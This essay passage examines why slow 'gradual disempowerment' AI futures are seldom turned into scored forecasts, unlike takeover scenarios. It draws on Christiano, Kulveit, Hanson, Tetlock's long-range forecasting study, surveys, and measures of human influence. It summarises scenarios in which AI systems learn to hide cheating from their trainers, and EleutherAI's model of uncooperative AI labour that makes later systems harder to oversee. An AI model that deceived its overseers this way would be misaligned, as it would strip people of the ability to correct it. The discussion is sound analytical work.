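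Christiano does make forecasts, so a refusal to forecast can't be what has kept Part I off the scorecards. But all the dates he gave in 2026 are for superintelligence and takeover. He has not necessarily changed his mind about the rest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, finds the picture remarkably close to what Christiano might have outlined in 2016, apart from the timing. Christiano also wrote in the 2019 post that with fast enough progress, his expectations would "start to look more like the caricature", with the trouble occurring inside an AI lab rather than across the world. His main short-term worry in 2026 is that laboratories are automating their own research, which could cause progress of that kind. He may now consider the slow version less likely.

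### How Kulveit and Hanson describe their claims

Kulveit and colleagues use the language of illustration when they present gradual disempowerment as "an alternative scenario" that they "explore", and argue that it "could lead" to a permanent loss of human influence. In their summary, they are much firmer about the earlier steps, predicting that decision-makers "will soon face pressures to reduce human involvement" and that those who resist will eventually be replaced by those who don't. The last of their six core claims is a conditional prediction that if the economy, culture and states drift far enough from human interests, this "would likely culminate" in disempowerment. They treat extinction as a plausible result.

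Part of the account is easy to measure. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour has received about 60% of US economic output for over a century, and that even in their milder version of the economic transition, this share gradually tends towards zero. To turn that into a forecast, someone would only need to add a year and a percentage. One of the six authors, Deger Turan, lists an affiliation with Metaculus, a website where people answer forecasting questions. The team therefore had someone who could have helped write such a question, so its absence looks more like a choice than an oversight.

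*The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson, is a much more openly predictive account without a climax. Hanson imagines a world in which companies scan human brains and run them as software. These emulations, or "ems", take over most jobs, live in a few hot, crowded cities, and earn barely enough to pay for the computers they run on. Competition among vast numbers of ems drives these changes. Hanson deliberately studies the settled em economy and leaves out the transition to it, where a climax would probably come.

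According to the book's publicity, some people think we can't know the future, and Hanson "sets out to prove them wrong". He assumes that ems are cheap, then applies standard results from physics, economics and other fields to "predict the details". He chooses each further assumption because it is either the most likely or simple enough to support more analysis. An assumption chosen for simplicity belongs to a model, not a forecast, and readers can't always tell why a given assumption was chosen. Still, Hanson intends the result to tell readers something about the real future. The Future of Life Institute quotes him as offering a baseline of "what is likely to happen if we do nothing". In a grant proposal on Open Philanthropy's website, he planned three years of work on another multipolar AI future and classed it as predicting likely outcomes rather than recommending choices.

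Fitch reports in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future* that Hanson put the odds of a completely accurate forecast below one in a thousand. Hanson told Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality* that the scenario "may not happen". He argued that if the future deserves a hundred books, every scenario with at least a 1% chance deserves one of them. He also said people should set up betting markets on which technologies will arrive and when.

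Such odds follow from the book's length and don't mean that it isn't a forecast. If a writer makes 30 independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.8³⁰, or about 1 in 800. On average, 24 of the 30 will be true, which would be an excellent record. A writer can therefore be almost certain that her scenario is wrong somewhere and still consider each claim in it likely to be true.

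Reviewers treated Hanson's claims as predictions despite the hedging. A critic at Econlib (2016) put him at the 20th percentile of tenured social science professors for accuracy and at least the 99th for number of forecasts. The critic believed people would copy the most robot-like workers and treat them as slaves, which would make at least 90% of Hanson's details wrong. Slate Star Codex disputed Hanson's claim that "it is possible to forecast the future". Of the earlier forecasters Hanson cited, the reviewer thought only John Watkins, writing in 1900, had attempted anything comparable in scope, and judged just eight of Watkins's 28 predictions even somewhat correct. Nobody has built an em, so neither critic could grade Hanson against events, but both argued about how accurate he was likely to be, which readers of Christiano and Critch have seldom done.

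### Scenarios that test plans

Scenario planning is the most respectable precedent for describing a future without predicting it. Pierre Wack, a planner at the oil company Shell, made the method famous in the 1970s. He and his colleagues described several futures for the oil business and had managers consider how their plans would fare in each. Managers can discover that a plan works only while oil is cheap without agreeing on how likely expensive oil is. The exercise can be useful even if none of the futures comes about.

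CFG, a European think tank, has applied the method to advanced AI and calls its scenarios "not predictive". Its researchers began with 25 factors that might matter to policymakers and kept nine. These include whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, and whether at least 20 countries and regions, among them the US, the EU and China, adopt a binding agreement that restricts the most powerful models. Nine yes-or-no factors give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten types. It left out futures in which powerful, publicly downloadable models spread without large-scale misuse. The researchers say such futures aren't unlikely but misuse matters more for policy decisions, a reason that wouldn't justify leaving a likely future out of a forecast.

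Judged by this method, the accounts without a climax are unusual scenarios. Planners need futures different enough that a plan that works in one may fail in another. Christiano tells a single story in two parts and calls it the more realistic one. Critch writes several versions, but he varies the steps to show that the ending stays the same. Hanson's imagined shelf of a hundred books is closer to what Wack did, except that Hanson also wants to use a market to estimate how likely each book is.

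Hanson's addition resembles J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock's 2020 proposal to combine scenario planning with forecasting. Planners would imagine a range of futures, and forecasters would then answer questions about early events that would show which one is approaching. Most of CFG's factors have numerical thresholds and need only a deadline to be used this way. One factor, a rise of at least five percentage points in US unemployment because of AI, would suit an account like Kulveit's well, though the team set it aside as a consequence of the others. So even if Christiano and Critch were only illustrating, somebody else could have scored the early parts of their stories.

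### Disclaimers in stories with a climax

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote a story with a climax and is no less modest about it than writers of stories without one. His example counts against the view that modest aims explain why people score some futures and not others. In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, published on his blog Cold Takes, companies use AI for customer service and later for scientific research. Whenever they catch a system cheating, they train it to stop. The incidents become rarer, but only because the systems are learning not to get caught, and eventually AI systems with goals of their own run the world.

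Karnofsky introduces the story as "more about visualizing possibilities than about providing arguments". He made it concrete on purpose, and concludes that it is "very unlikely that the details will match the future". Yet he also calls it his "basic default picture" of what happens if people pay little attention to the dangers. Like Christiano, he describes what he considers the likely course of events under a condition, without insisting on the details. Christiano told Wei Dai that sudden progress or a merger of AI-run companies would change the detailed picture but not its broad outline. Karnofsky thinks the early commercial uses of AI are in some ways harder to predict than the long-run consequences, and Critch similarly claims to know the ending better than the steps.

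Kokotajlo and his co-authors were bolder with "AI 2027", which they offered as a best guess and meant to be accurate. They too acknowledged that predicting how superhuman AI would arrive was impossible, though worth attempting. The AI Futures Project still graded the scenario's numbers for 2025. Nobody appears to have scored Karnofsky's story, which has a climax but gives no years for its stages.

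A disclaimer alone therefore can't explain the difference in treatment. Writers attach disclaimers to futures with and without a climax, and critics assessed Hanson's accuracy despite his. Whether an author openly claims to be predicting may matter more. Hanson set out to show that the future is knowable, and Kokotajlo's team said they were aiming for accuracy, so both invited readers to check their predictions. Christiano's plainest statement that he was describing the most likely failure came in a reply to a commenter, which most people who cite the post would never see.

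## The view that slow structural change cannot be forecast

The most sceptical writers on forecasting think people can only guess how whole societies will change over decades. In their view, a forecast of the Production Web would still be a guess, even if the forecaster openly called it a prediction and gave it a date and a probability. If they are right, nobody scores climax-free futures because a score would only measure luck.

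Even in a simple trend, errors grow with time, so a mistake about the rate that is hard to notice now can ruin a long-range forecast. In the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, labour's share of US economic output, now about 60%, shrinks towards zero. Suppose, with invented figures, that one forecaster expects the share to lose 1% of its value each year and another expects 3%. After five years they predict shares of 57% and 52%, a difference that a recession could hide. After 25 years they predict 47% and 28%, which would mean very different societies.

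In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues describe "radical sceptics", who compare societies to the weather, where tiny errors in the starting data make a forecast useless within weeks. These sceptics doubt that anyone can tell whether a society that has left its expected course will return to it or drift further away, and they attribute any good long-range forecasting record to luck. Their opponents, the "moderate meliorists", agree that accuracy falls with time but expect it to fall at different rates for different topics.

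Unlike the weather, people also react to forecasts. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does. A forecast can prevent what it predicts, too. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that most large companies will run without human managers by 2045. Alarmed readers get a law passed that prevents the change, and she receives a Brier score of 0.36, although she may have been right about a world without the law. Slow change gives people decades to respond, so this difficulty should be greater for Christiano's Part I than for "AI 2027", where most of the action takes place within a few years.

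### Jedlička on resistance and branching

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, centres his critique on people's reactions. He finds that the scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues and of Kasirzadeh include reinforcing feedback, in which each loss makes the next one easier, but not dampening feedback, in which harm provokes a response that slows the process. As he reads them, society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, and Kulveit and colleagues deal with the possibility of revolution mainly by assuming that security forces equipped with AI would prevent it.

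Jedlička thinks history makes such passivity unlikely. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to win rules on the use of AI. He points out that AI often threatens skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than earlier workers did. Other people would defend AI because their jobs depend on it or because they have grown attached to an AI companion. He imagines "AI-loyalists" in conflict with "anti-AI radicals", and expects the outcome to differ between countries. The European Union's protections for workers might reduce the disruption, while the Chinese government might control both the technology and what people say about it.

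A single event can also fix the course of a technology for a long time. The United States once had more than twenty incompatible railway gauges, and according to Jedlička it settled on one largely because the Union won the Civil War. A forecaster in 1850 would have needed to foresee the war and its winner to know which gauge American trains would use in 1900. For reasons like this, he expects the future of AI to branch many times and thinks a single path to worldwide disempowerment is improbable.

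He calls the most dramatic kind of reaction a "social singularity". This is a sudden break in the course of society that people cause because they expect a technological singularity, which is a threshold in the development of AI. The reaction has to be strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so protests or slow regulation are not enough. A social singularity could happen years before the technology arrives and even prevent it, in which case the prediction of a technological singularity would have been self-defeating. But people might also ignore the warnings, and the technology would then arrive anyway.

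Unlike most writers who cite gradual disempowerment, Jedlička treats it as a forecast. He calls the forecasts in this class of work "rather unlikely", which concerns their accuracy, not their usefulness. That judgment is itself a forecast, though he gives no number. It fits his belief that the future branches, because a path with many forks is as unlikely to come true in full as Hanson's long list of claims.

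The argument is stronger against forecasts of how change will unfold than against forecasts of its eventual outcome. Critch also expects that events could unfold in many ways, but claims that competition leads to the same outcome in most of them. To answer him, Jedlička would have to show that resistance to a technology changes the eventual outcome. The machine-breakers' revolts don't show this, since looms and threshing machines spread anyway, and Jedlička himself says that the revolts' direct impact was often short-lived. A supporter of Kulveit could accept that there will be riots, strikes and new political parties, and still expect people to lose their influence.

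Jedlička also concedes that he can imagine the world following the gradual scenarios for an extended period before a sudden revolt interrupts them. In that case, many forecasts about the early steps would come true, and a grader could record them. Like Shulman, who doubted that a half-controlled world could last, he objects mainly to the idea that the slide would continue smoothly to the end. He suggests that the rivalry between the United States and China in "AI 2027" may be closer to reality, because it involves conflict and countries that move at different speeds. His own alternative might also have a climax, if a social singularity settled the outcome. But he thinks its timing and character are hard to predict, and a clairvoyant would have to ask him how much redirection is enough.

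### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

Whether anyone can forecast 25 years ahead is partly an empirical question. Tetlock asked 13 people for long-range forecasts in 1988 and another 34 in 1997, and he and his colleagues scored the forecasts in 2022. To give forecasters a "sporting chance", they used slow-motion variables, which rarely change over decades. In each round, people estimated how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. A declaration counted only if at least one verifiable test explosion backed it up.

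The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about borders. Some were about secession, which counted only if at least one other state recognized it. The rest were about whether force or negotiation would move a boundary between two states. The researchers classed people as experts if they said they had worked on the subject, or in 1997 if they had written about it. This gave four proliferation experts in the first round and eleven in the second, and nine experts on borders.

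India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea tested one in 2006. Pakistan and North Korea were on the list in both rounds, so the three countries account for five of the 42 proliferation questions, a base rate of 12% over 25 years. Borders changed in nine of the 40 cases, or 23%.

| Brier score (lower is better) | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
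| Nuclear weapons: experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.034 |
| Nuclear weapons: non-experts | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.057 |
| Nuclear weapons: always giving the base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Borders: experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.097 |
| Borders: non-experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.092 |
| Borders: always giving the base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

The base-rate rows are a demanding comparison because they show what someone would have scored by knowing in advance how often changes would occur, but not where. Proliferation experts easily beat those scores. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that didn't, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were on the edge of declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan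 tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006.

Expertise made no measurable difference to forecasts of border changes. Experts gave an average of 37% to the changes that happened within 25 years, slightly less than the 41% that non-experts gave. Error also grew faster than on proliferation, adding 0.005 to the Brier score each year instead of 0.002. When Tetlock and colleagues extended the curves, they found that border forecasters would do no better than a constant answer of 50% just after the 50-year mark, while proliferation experts would still beat it after a century.

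Tetlock and colleagues think the difference may arise because engineers understand how to build a bomb much better than political scientists understand why borders move. If so, borders are probably the better comparison for futures without a climax, in which people lose influence through politics and economic competition. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to rely on experts. But even on borders, both groups beat the base rate over 25 years, so the results don't support the claim that long-range forecasting is impossible.

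### How risk adds up

The researchers also tested whether people's forecasts for different periods were consistent with each other. If an event has the same probability *f* of happening each year, and the years are independent, the probability that it happens at least once in *T* years is

P = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

If the risk of nuclear war is 1% a year, the chance of a century without one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6%, so the chance of at least one war is 63.4%. Adding the yearly risks would give 100%, which is too high, and averaging them would give 1%, which is far too low.

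The same formula connects forecasts over shorter periods. Someone who gives an event a 20% chance in five years, and expects the risk to stay constant, should say 1 − 0.8² = 36% for ten years and 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% for 25. On average, people's answers were closer to this than to simple addition. But most of those who began with 10% or more raised their later estimates too little, as though anchored to their first number. The proliferation experts came closest to the formula.

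These findings rest on very little data. There were few participants, and they spent only about a minute on each country. The probability scale moved in steps of ten percentage points, and the researchers told participants to round very small chances down to zero, so 65% of all answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues admit to "loading the methodological dice" by asking easy questions about a placid period of history, and they expect accuracy to fall faster when base rates are unstable. Rapid progress in AI could easily make them unstable.

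The 1997 group also estimated the chance of nuclear war within ten years. On average, proliferation experts put it at 5% and non-experts at 13%. Because no war came, the experts scored better. If one had, they would have scored worse, at 0.85 against the non-experts' 0.73 (lower is better). Long-range forecasters' scores suffer most from a sudden disaster that experts have dismissed, so the sceptics' argument is at least as strong against stories with a climax. The argument also doesn't explain why people score "AI 2027", since the predictions that the AI Futures Project graded looked less than a year ahead, and someone could score the next year of a slow process too.

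### Rare events and steady slides

The variables in Tetlock's study were slow only in the sense that they seldom changed. When they did change, it was usually through an event that people could identify and date. For example, North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006, and a secession counted once another state recognised it.

Even with such clear events, Tetlock and colleagues had to consider some disputes. India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974, so it was arguably already a nuclear power before its 1998 tests. It was also debatable whether the border between China and India had changed. When they reversed their answer to that question, the average 25-year score on borders worsened from 0.15 to 0.17. They could treat these cases as exceptions because most answers were obvious. If they had asked whether people in each country would still control their government in 2022,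 most answers might have been disputed.

In gradual disempowerment, people lose a little influence each year. It doesn't happen in any particular year, so a forecaster has no yearly risk to put into the formula. She also has no base rate, because nobody has agreed on what would count as an earlier case. A threshold for labour's share of output would give her an event to forecast, but labour income is an imperfect measure of human influence. People might live on dividends or a state pension and still control their government, or earn good wages under a government that ignores them.

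Tetlock's results suggest that people can foresee some rare, well-defined events 25 years ahead, but leave open the main question of whether people can foresee a loss of influence. Testing that requires agreement on how to recognise such a loss, which several groups began working on in 2025 and 2026.

### Counting AI use, votes and rubber stamps

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, written for the research organisation RAND, state that "no widely accepted metrics exist" for the erosion of human decision-making. AI use is the easiest thing to count, but it can mislead. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example that if all programmers use AI to write their code, they may have lost control of their work, or they may simply be getting more done. *Tracking AI Influence*, a small public dashboard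 for indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and society, has the same problem, because AI can become more influential without people becoming less so. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Kulveit and colleagues include distinguishing helpful uses from displacement among their research priorities.

Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking decisive coalitions, which are groups that can settle a decision if their members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would lose this power when any member left. They would track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how many of their members are human. In a hypothetical committee of five that decides by majority vote, any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten of them. If AI systems replace the human members one at a time, the number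 of all-human minimal coalitions falls from ten to four, then to one, then to zero. After two replacements, humans still hold three of the five seats but have lost nine of the ten ways to decide something by themselves.

This could support good forecasts about bodies with written rules, such as whether any central bank will let an AI system vote on interest rates by 2032. Moon and Boudreaux also define an end state, in which one minimal coalition decides everything. That comes closer than most proposals to giving the process a marker, though a small group of human rulers would meet the definition too. They warn that AI systems can gain power by shaping which options reach the humans who decide. Counting the committee seats held by AI systems would miss this influence, since every member might still be human.

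A count of seats would also miss people who approve whatever the software recommends. The forum post proposes catching them by sending human overseers decisions they ought to reject and seeing whether they do. Somebody could measure each year what share of these planted errors the overseers miss, and forecast it. One commenter replied that such tests would mostly find failures that are easy to imagine, and that overseers may notice a problem but do nothing for fear of legal liability. The test still comes closer to measuring influence than statistics on AI use do, because it checks whether the human's approval makes any difference.

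### What a number for human influence would mean

Other researchers have tried to define influence or power mathematically. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a paper about how AI advice can reduce one person's control, sets four requirements for a measure of power. The measure should not depend on assumptions about which goals a person is likely to have, should reward steering rather than luck, should have clear meanings for zero and one, and should support an index of loss.

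One measure, POWER, takes the best result a person could achieve for each of many possible goals and averages them. Someone who is rewarded whatever she does would score highly without influencing anything. Another measure, confusingly called empowerment, captures how much a person's actions can affect the future, but not whether she can get what she wants. In the forum post's example, an AI system hands you a remote control for the universe but doesn't tell you what the buttons do.

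These definitions concern one person at a time, and combining them for a whole society raises further problems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a scale for humanity's effective influence that runs from 0 (none) to 1 (strong). It presents this as conceptual shorthand and acknowledges that placing a society on the scale involves value judgements about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every fact about 2040 and still give it different scores. A single number also doesn't show how influence is distributed among people.

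The paper also counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost every realistic way to recover their influence. A grader could check in 2040 whether people had lost influence, but she would struggle to establish that they could never get it back. A forecast about the loss alone would be easier to score.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

The largest body of data comes from *Who's in Charge?*, a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, two of whom also worked on the original gradual disempowerment paper. The study used AI models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that could distort a person's view of reality, replace their own value judgements, or lead them to hand over decisions that should reflect their values. More than 95% of the main classifier's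 answers were within one level of human ratings on a four-level scale from none to severe.

About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) showed severe potential to distort someone's view of reality. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those about software development. In some cases the researchers could see that harm had followed. Some users had sent messages that Claude drafted and later regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me".

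Part of this could support a forecast with little extra work. Someone could predict the rate of severe cases in December 2028 under the same classifier, if Anthropic were willing to repeat the study. Among conversations on which users submitted feedback, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, which hints at a trend. But people who submit feedback are not a random sample, and the researchers say that changes in who gave feedback might explain the rise.

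The larger problem is that the study defines disempowerment relative to a person's situation. Even a prisoner can be empowered if she understands her circumstances and acts on her own values. Everyone in the world Kulveit and colleagues describe could meet that standard while having no say in the economy or government. The researchers suggest one connection between the two kinds of disempowerment. Teams of humans and AI systems may outcompete people working alone before AI replaces people altogether, and if the human members had stopped acting on their own values, important work would drift away from human values too. A rising rate in the Claude data would be a warning of this, but a low rate would be weak evidence that people still had influence over their institutions.

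### EleutherAI's model of a slow loss of control

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, has built a mathematical model that is closer to a forecast. It covers the AI labour that goes into developing new AI, and divides that labour into cooperative and uncooperative work. Uncooperative work makes later systems harder to oversee and tends to reproduce itself in them. The model includes the erosion of measurement from Part I of Christiano's post as well as the influence-seeking systems from Part II. Its central equation is

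*q*′ = γ(*F*ᵤ/*F* − *q*)

Here *q* is the uncooperative share of AI labour, *q*′ is its rate of change, *F*ᵤ/*F* is the fraction of new AI labour that turns out uncooperative, and γ is how fast new systems replace old ones. EleutherAI sets γ at 1.75. Suppose 5% of existing AI labour is uncooperative, but 7% of new AI labour is. The uncooperative share then begins to rise at a rate of 1.75 × (0.07 − 0.05) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points in the time it takes total AI labour to grow about 2.7-fold. Monitoring and repair lower the uncooperative fraction of new labour, while mistakes in training raise it.

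With the group's central estimates, the share starts at 5% and settles near 25%. It passes 10%, which EleutherAI treats as the threshold for high risk, about 1.4 years after AI labour contributes as much to AI development as human labour does. Nothing special happens at parity or at any other point. The group concludes that no single "handoff" decides whether people keep control, so its estimates quantify a future without a climax.

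EleutherAI's estimates of the uncooperative share today are very uncertain and range as high as 67%. If mistakes in training produced about half as much uncooperative labour as the group assumes, the share would stay below 10%. But the model also implies checkable claims. One is that newer audits of an old AI model should find more misbehaviour than earlier audits did, and the group found support for this in Anthropic's published test results. Another is that, without a change in policy, the rate of misbehaviour that developers observe will bend upwards as AI takes over more of the work. Adding a named audit and a deadline would make this second claim an ordinary forecast.

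The model can also be used to estimate how informative an early sign would be. EleutherAI ran it many times with different assumptions, and 35% of the simulated futures ended well. When observed misbehaviour at parity was no higher than today, 60% ended well, compared with 29% otherwise. This good sign therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2.8 in favour of a good ending. The same observation is more informative later, when AI labour is five times human labour. At that point, 79% of futures ended well after the good sign and 22% after the bad one. Even then, a good record does not guarantee a good ending, because every simulated future that ended well had a counterpart that ended badly even though its observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the good one's.

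None of this measures human influence over society. If every AI system cooperated fully with its developers, the uncooperative share would be zero, but people could still lose their jobs, their political influence and eventually their say in how society is run. EleutherAI thinks the model might be adaptable to gradual disempowerment but has not tried to adapt it.

The model also assumes that policy stays constant, although EleutherAI hopes that work like this will lead to an early-warning system that people act on. Jedlička's point about reactions applies here too, since a successful warning would make the original prediction false. A forecaster could make the prediction conditional on developers devoting no more of their effort to monitoring than they do now. If that share rose, she would have to cancel the question, so her forecast could not be scored in the futures where people acted on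 the warning.

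## The view that the AI risk community counts too narrow a range of claims as predictions

Someone has to write a question before anyone can forecast the answer. If the people who write questions about AI picture the future as a series of thresholds that may end in catastrophe, forecasters will spend their effort on when AI will cross those thresholds and how likely a takeover is, and nobody will estimate the probability of a future that has neither. Critics who allege bias say that this has happened, and that it has little to do with how likely such futures are.

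O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, make a similar complaint about surveys. They write that most earlier surveys asked AI researchers when a technology would pass some threshold or how likely a catastrophe was, and that this hides how varied and uncertain researchers' views are. In mid-2024 they asked more than 4,000 researchers to name their biggest worry about AI. Only 3% named existential risk. More named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or the effect on jobs (7%), while about 4% named inequality and another 4% or so named the concentration of power.

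Several of these worries are among the disruptions that Kasirzadeh thinks could build up to a collapse. But someone can worry about misinformation without forecasting that people will lose control of their institutions. O'Donovan and colleagues want researchers and policymakers to work on harms that already concern the public, not to produce more forecasts of slow change. Hardly anyone has asked members of the risk community which futures they think are likely, so it is hard to tell whether they neglect those futures.

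### What researchers thought likely in 2020

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers at leading organisations in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They published a summary the next year. Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimate the probability that each of five scenarios was the cause. In the scenario called "Superintelligence", after Nick Bostrom's book, a single hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world. Two more scenarios came from Parts I and II of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, and the last two were deliberate misuse of AI and a war made worse by AI. Respondents could also assign probability to "other scenarios".

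The median probabilities for the five scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. The means were higher, at 15% to 18% for the five and 25% for "other", because a few people were very confident. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more. Part I, Christiano's whimper, had a mean of 18%, while Part II and "Superintelligence" had 16% each. So the researchers, taken together, thought the whimper was about as likely as a single AI system seizing the world. Clarke and his co-authors noted that "Superintelligence" had nonetheless received far more scrutiny than the others.

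Individual researchers disagreed a great deal. Nearly all (96%) gave at least one scenario a probability of 10% or less, and 64% gave at least three scenarios a probability that low. For "Superintelligence", the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%, and answers differed from the mean by an average of 13 percentage points. If the respondents had split into six equal camps, each certain of a different scenario, that average would have been about 28 points. Respondents also had little confidence in their own estimates. On a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as they would be about the odds of a fair die), the median respondent chose 2.

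These results count against the claim that the field ignored Part I because it thought Part I implausible. They are weaker evidence of a bias against futures without a climax, because war and misuse can have climaxes as dramatic as any takeover, and they too had received less scrutiny than "Superintelligence". Most of the scenarios that respondents described under "other" had no public write-up. The field seems to have concentrated on one famous story and neglected nearly everything else. The survey team also based its claim about scrutiny on an impression and did not count papers or hours of work.

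Respondents could choose Part I if people had permanently lost *some* influence over the future, a weaker condition than Part II's, which required extinction or the loss of all influence. But the survey excluded from Part I any case in which Part II or "Superintelligence" also happened. Christiano had told Shulman that a takeover would follow Part I, perhaps within a year, so a respondent who agreed with him could reasonably have put the whole story under Part II.

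The survey is more than six years old. It predates ChatGPT and the slow scenario's current name, which Kulveit and colleagues gave it. Opinions were already changing then, with 69% of respondents saying they had lowered their probability for "Superintelligence" since entering the field.

### Surveys since then

No later survey appears to have repeated the question. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which summarizes interviews with people in the field, gives no probabilities but reports that takeover by unaligned AI was the most common story of how AI could cause an existential disaster. Some interviewees rejected that story's assumptions, and some stressed instability, extreme inequality, the collapse of institutions or gradual disempowerment.

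Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and noted a lack of data on which scenarios experts find most plausible, a gap his survey doesn't fill. He asked them to agree or disagree with nine statements based on the most common objections from 42 earlier interviews, such as "Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives" and "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". The answers fell into two clusters, which he describes as seeing AI as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. The scenario described by Kulveit and colleagues fits neither, because in it people can lose their influence even if every AI system remains an obedient tool. An expert who agreed with them could give every "controllable tool" answer and so appear unconcerned.

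The most detailed recent survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, separates many more risks, 24 in all. Saeri, Graham, Noetel and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts to estimate how much harm each risk would do by 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which people give ratings anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise. One of the risks is "loss of human agency and autonomy", which the study's companion website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, defines partly as delegating key decisions to AI in ways that may leave people disempowered. Others include misaligned AI, the devaluation of human effort, and competition between developers or states.

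Loss of agency was not among the five risks the experts rated most severe, but two other ingredients of a slow scenario were. The experts estimated that, without extra precautions, competitive dynamics had a 17% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 and the concentration of power an 18% chance. Dangerous capabilities had the highest figure, 21.5%. The experts thus gave probabilities for structural causes and ranked them close to weapons and cyberattacks.

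We still can't tell from these numbers how likely a future without a climax is. Saeri and colleagues count more than a million deaths or $100 billion of damage as catastrophic, as well as harms such as the collapse of democratic norms, so a market crash could qualify. The risks also overlap. A race between laboratories could end in a sudden takeover or a slow loss of influence, and the 17% estimate covers both. The five-year limit excludes most of a process that might take decades.

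Official documents have begun to include more gradual scenarios. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Kulveit and colleagues, lists gradual change as one way of losing control, and recommends research on it. This is evidence against the claim that the field has shut the idea out, though it concerns research priorities rather than forecasts.

### The questions that organisers choose

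Forecasting surveys show more directly which claims people count as predictions. The AI Digest, which runs a yearly survey on AI progress, asked 421 people eleven questions about 2025 in the survey that Epoch AI linked to an "AI 2027 worldview". Five were about scores on tests of skills that matter for AI research, such as programming and mathematics. Four were about whether OpenAI would raise its official risk levels for cybersecurity, weapons such as biological ones, persuasion and model autonomy. The other two were about the revenue of three AI companies and the share of Americans who would call technology the country's most important problem.

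The question about persuasion came closest to the cultural side of gradual disempowerment. It was the only one the organisers could not resolve, because OpenAI removed the persuasion category from its framework in April 2025. None of the eleven questions was about wages, the share of income that goes to labour, or whether officials still overrule the software that advises them.

The forecasters' views were much like those in the survey. Half expected AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction. They predicted most of the test scores well, but were less accurate about AI's effects on society. Their median forecast for the companies' combined annualised revenue was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to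 put technology first among the country's problems, and about 0.6% did. Epoch AI suspects that forecasters had worse data on real-world effects, and recommends collecting more. If that is right, the focus on test scores can reinforce itself, since forecasters practise where the data are good, and few people gather data on institutions because nobody is forecasting them. Christiano described institutions coming to pursue whatever they can measure, and forecasters may be doing the same.

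The survey's one-year horizon may have influenced its choice of questions as much as its outlook did. If labour's share of income started at 60% and lost 1% of its value in a year, it would fall to 59.4%. That change would be hard to separate from noise, and a question about it would be dull. AI test scores can double in a year. An organiser who wanted informative questions about the next twelve months would choose fast-moving variables even if she thought slow change was the bigger danger.

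Another problem is that surveys that look further ahead often combine extinction and disempowerment in one question. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. A respondent who gives a sudden takeover 22% and a slow loss of control 3% would answer 25%, and so would one who gives the reverse, so the answers don't show which of the two a respondent thinks is more likely.

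The comments suggest that respondents understood disempowerment in quite different ways. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it. A third asked how much control most people have over their own time even today.

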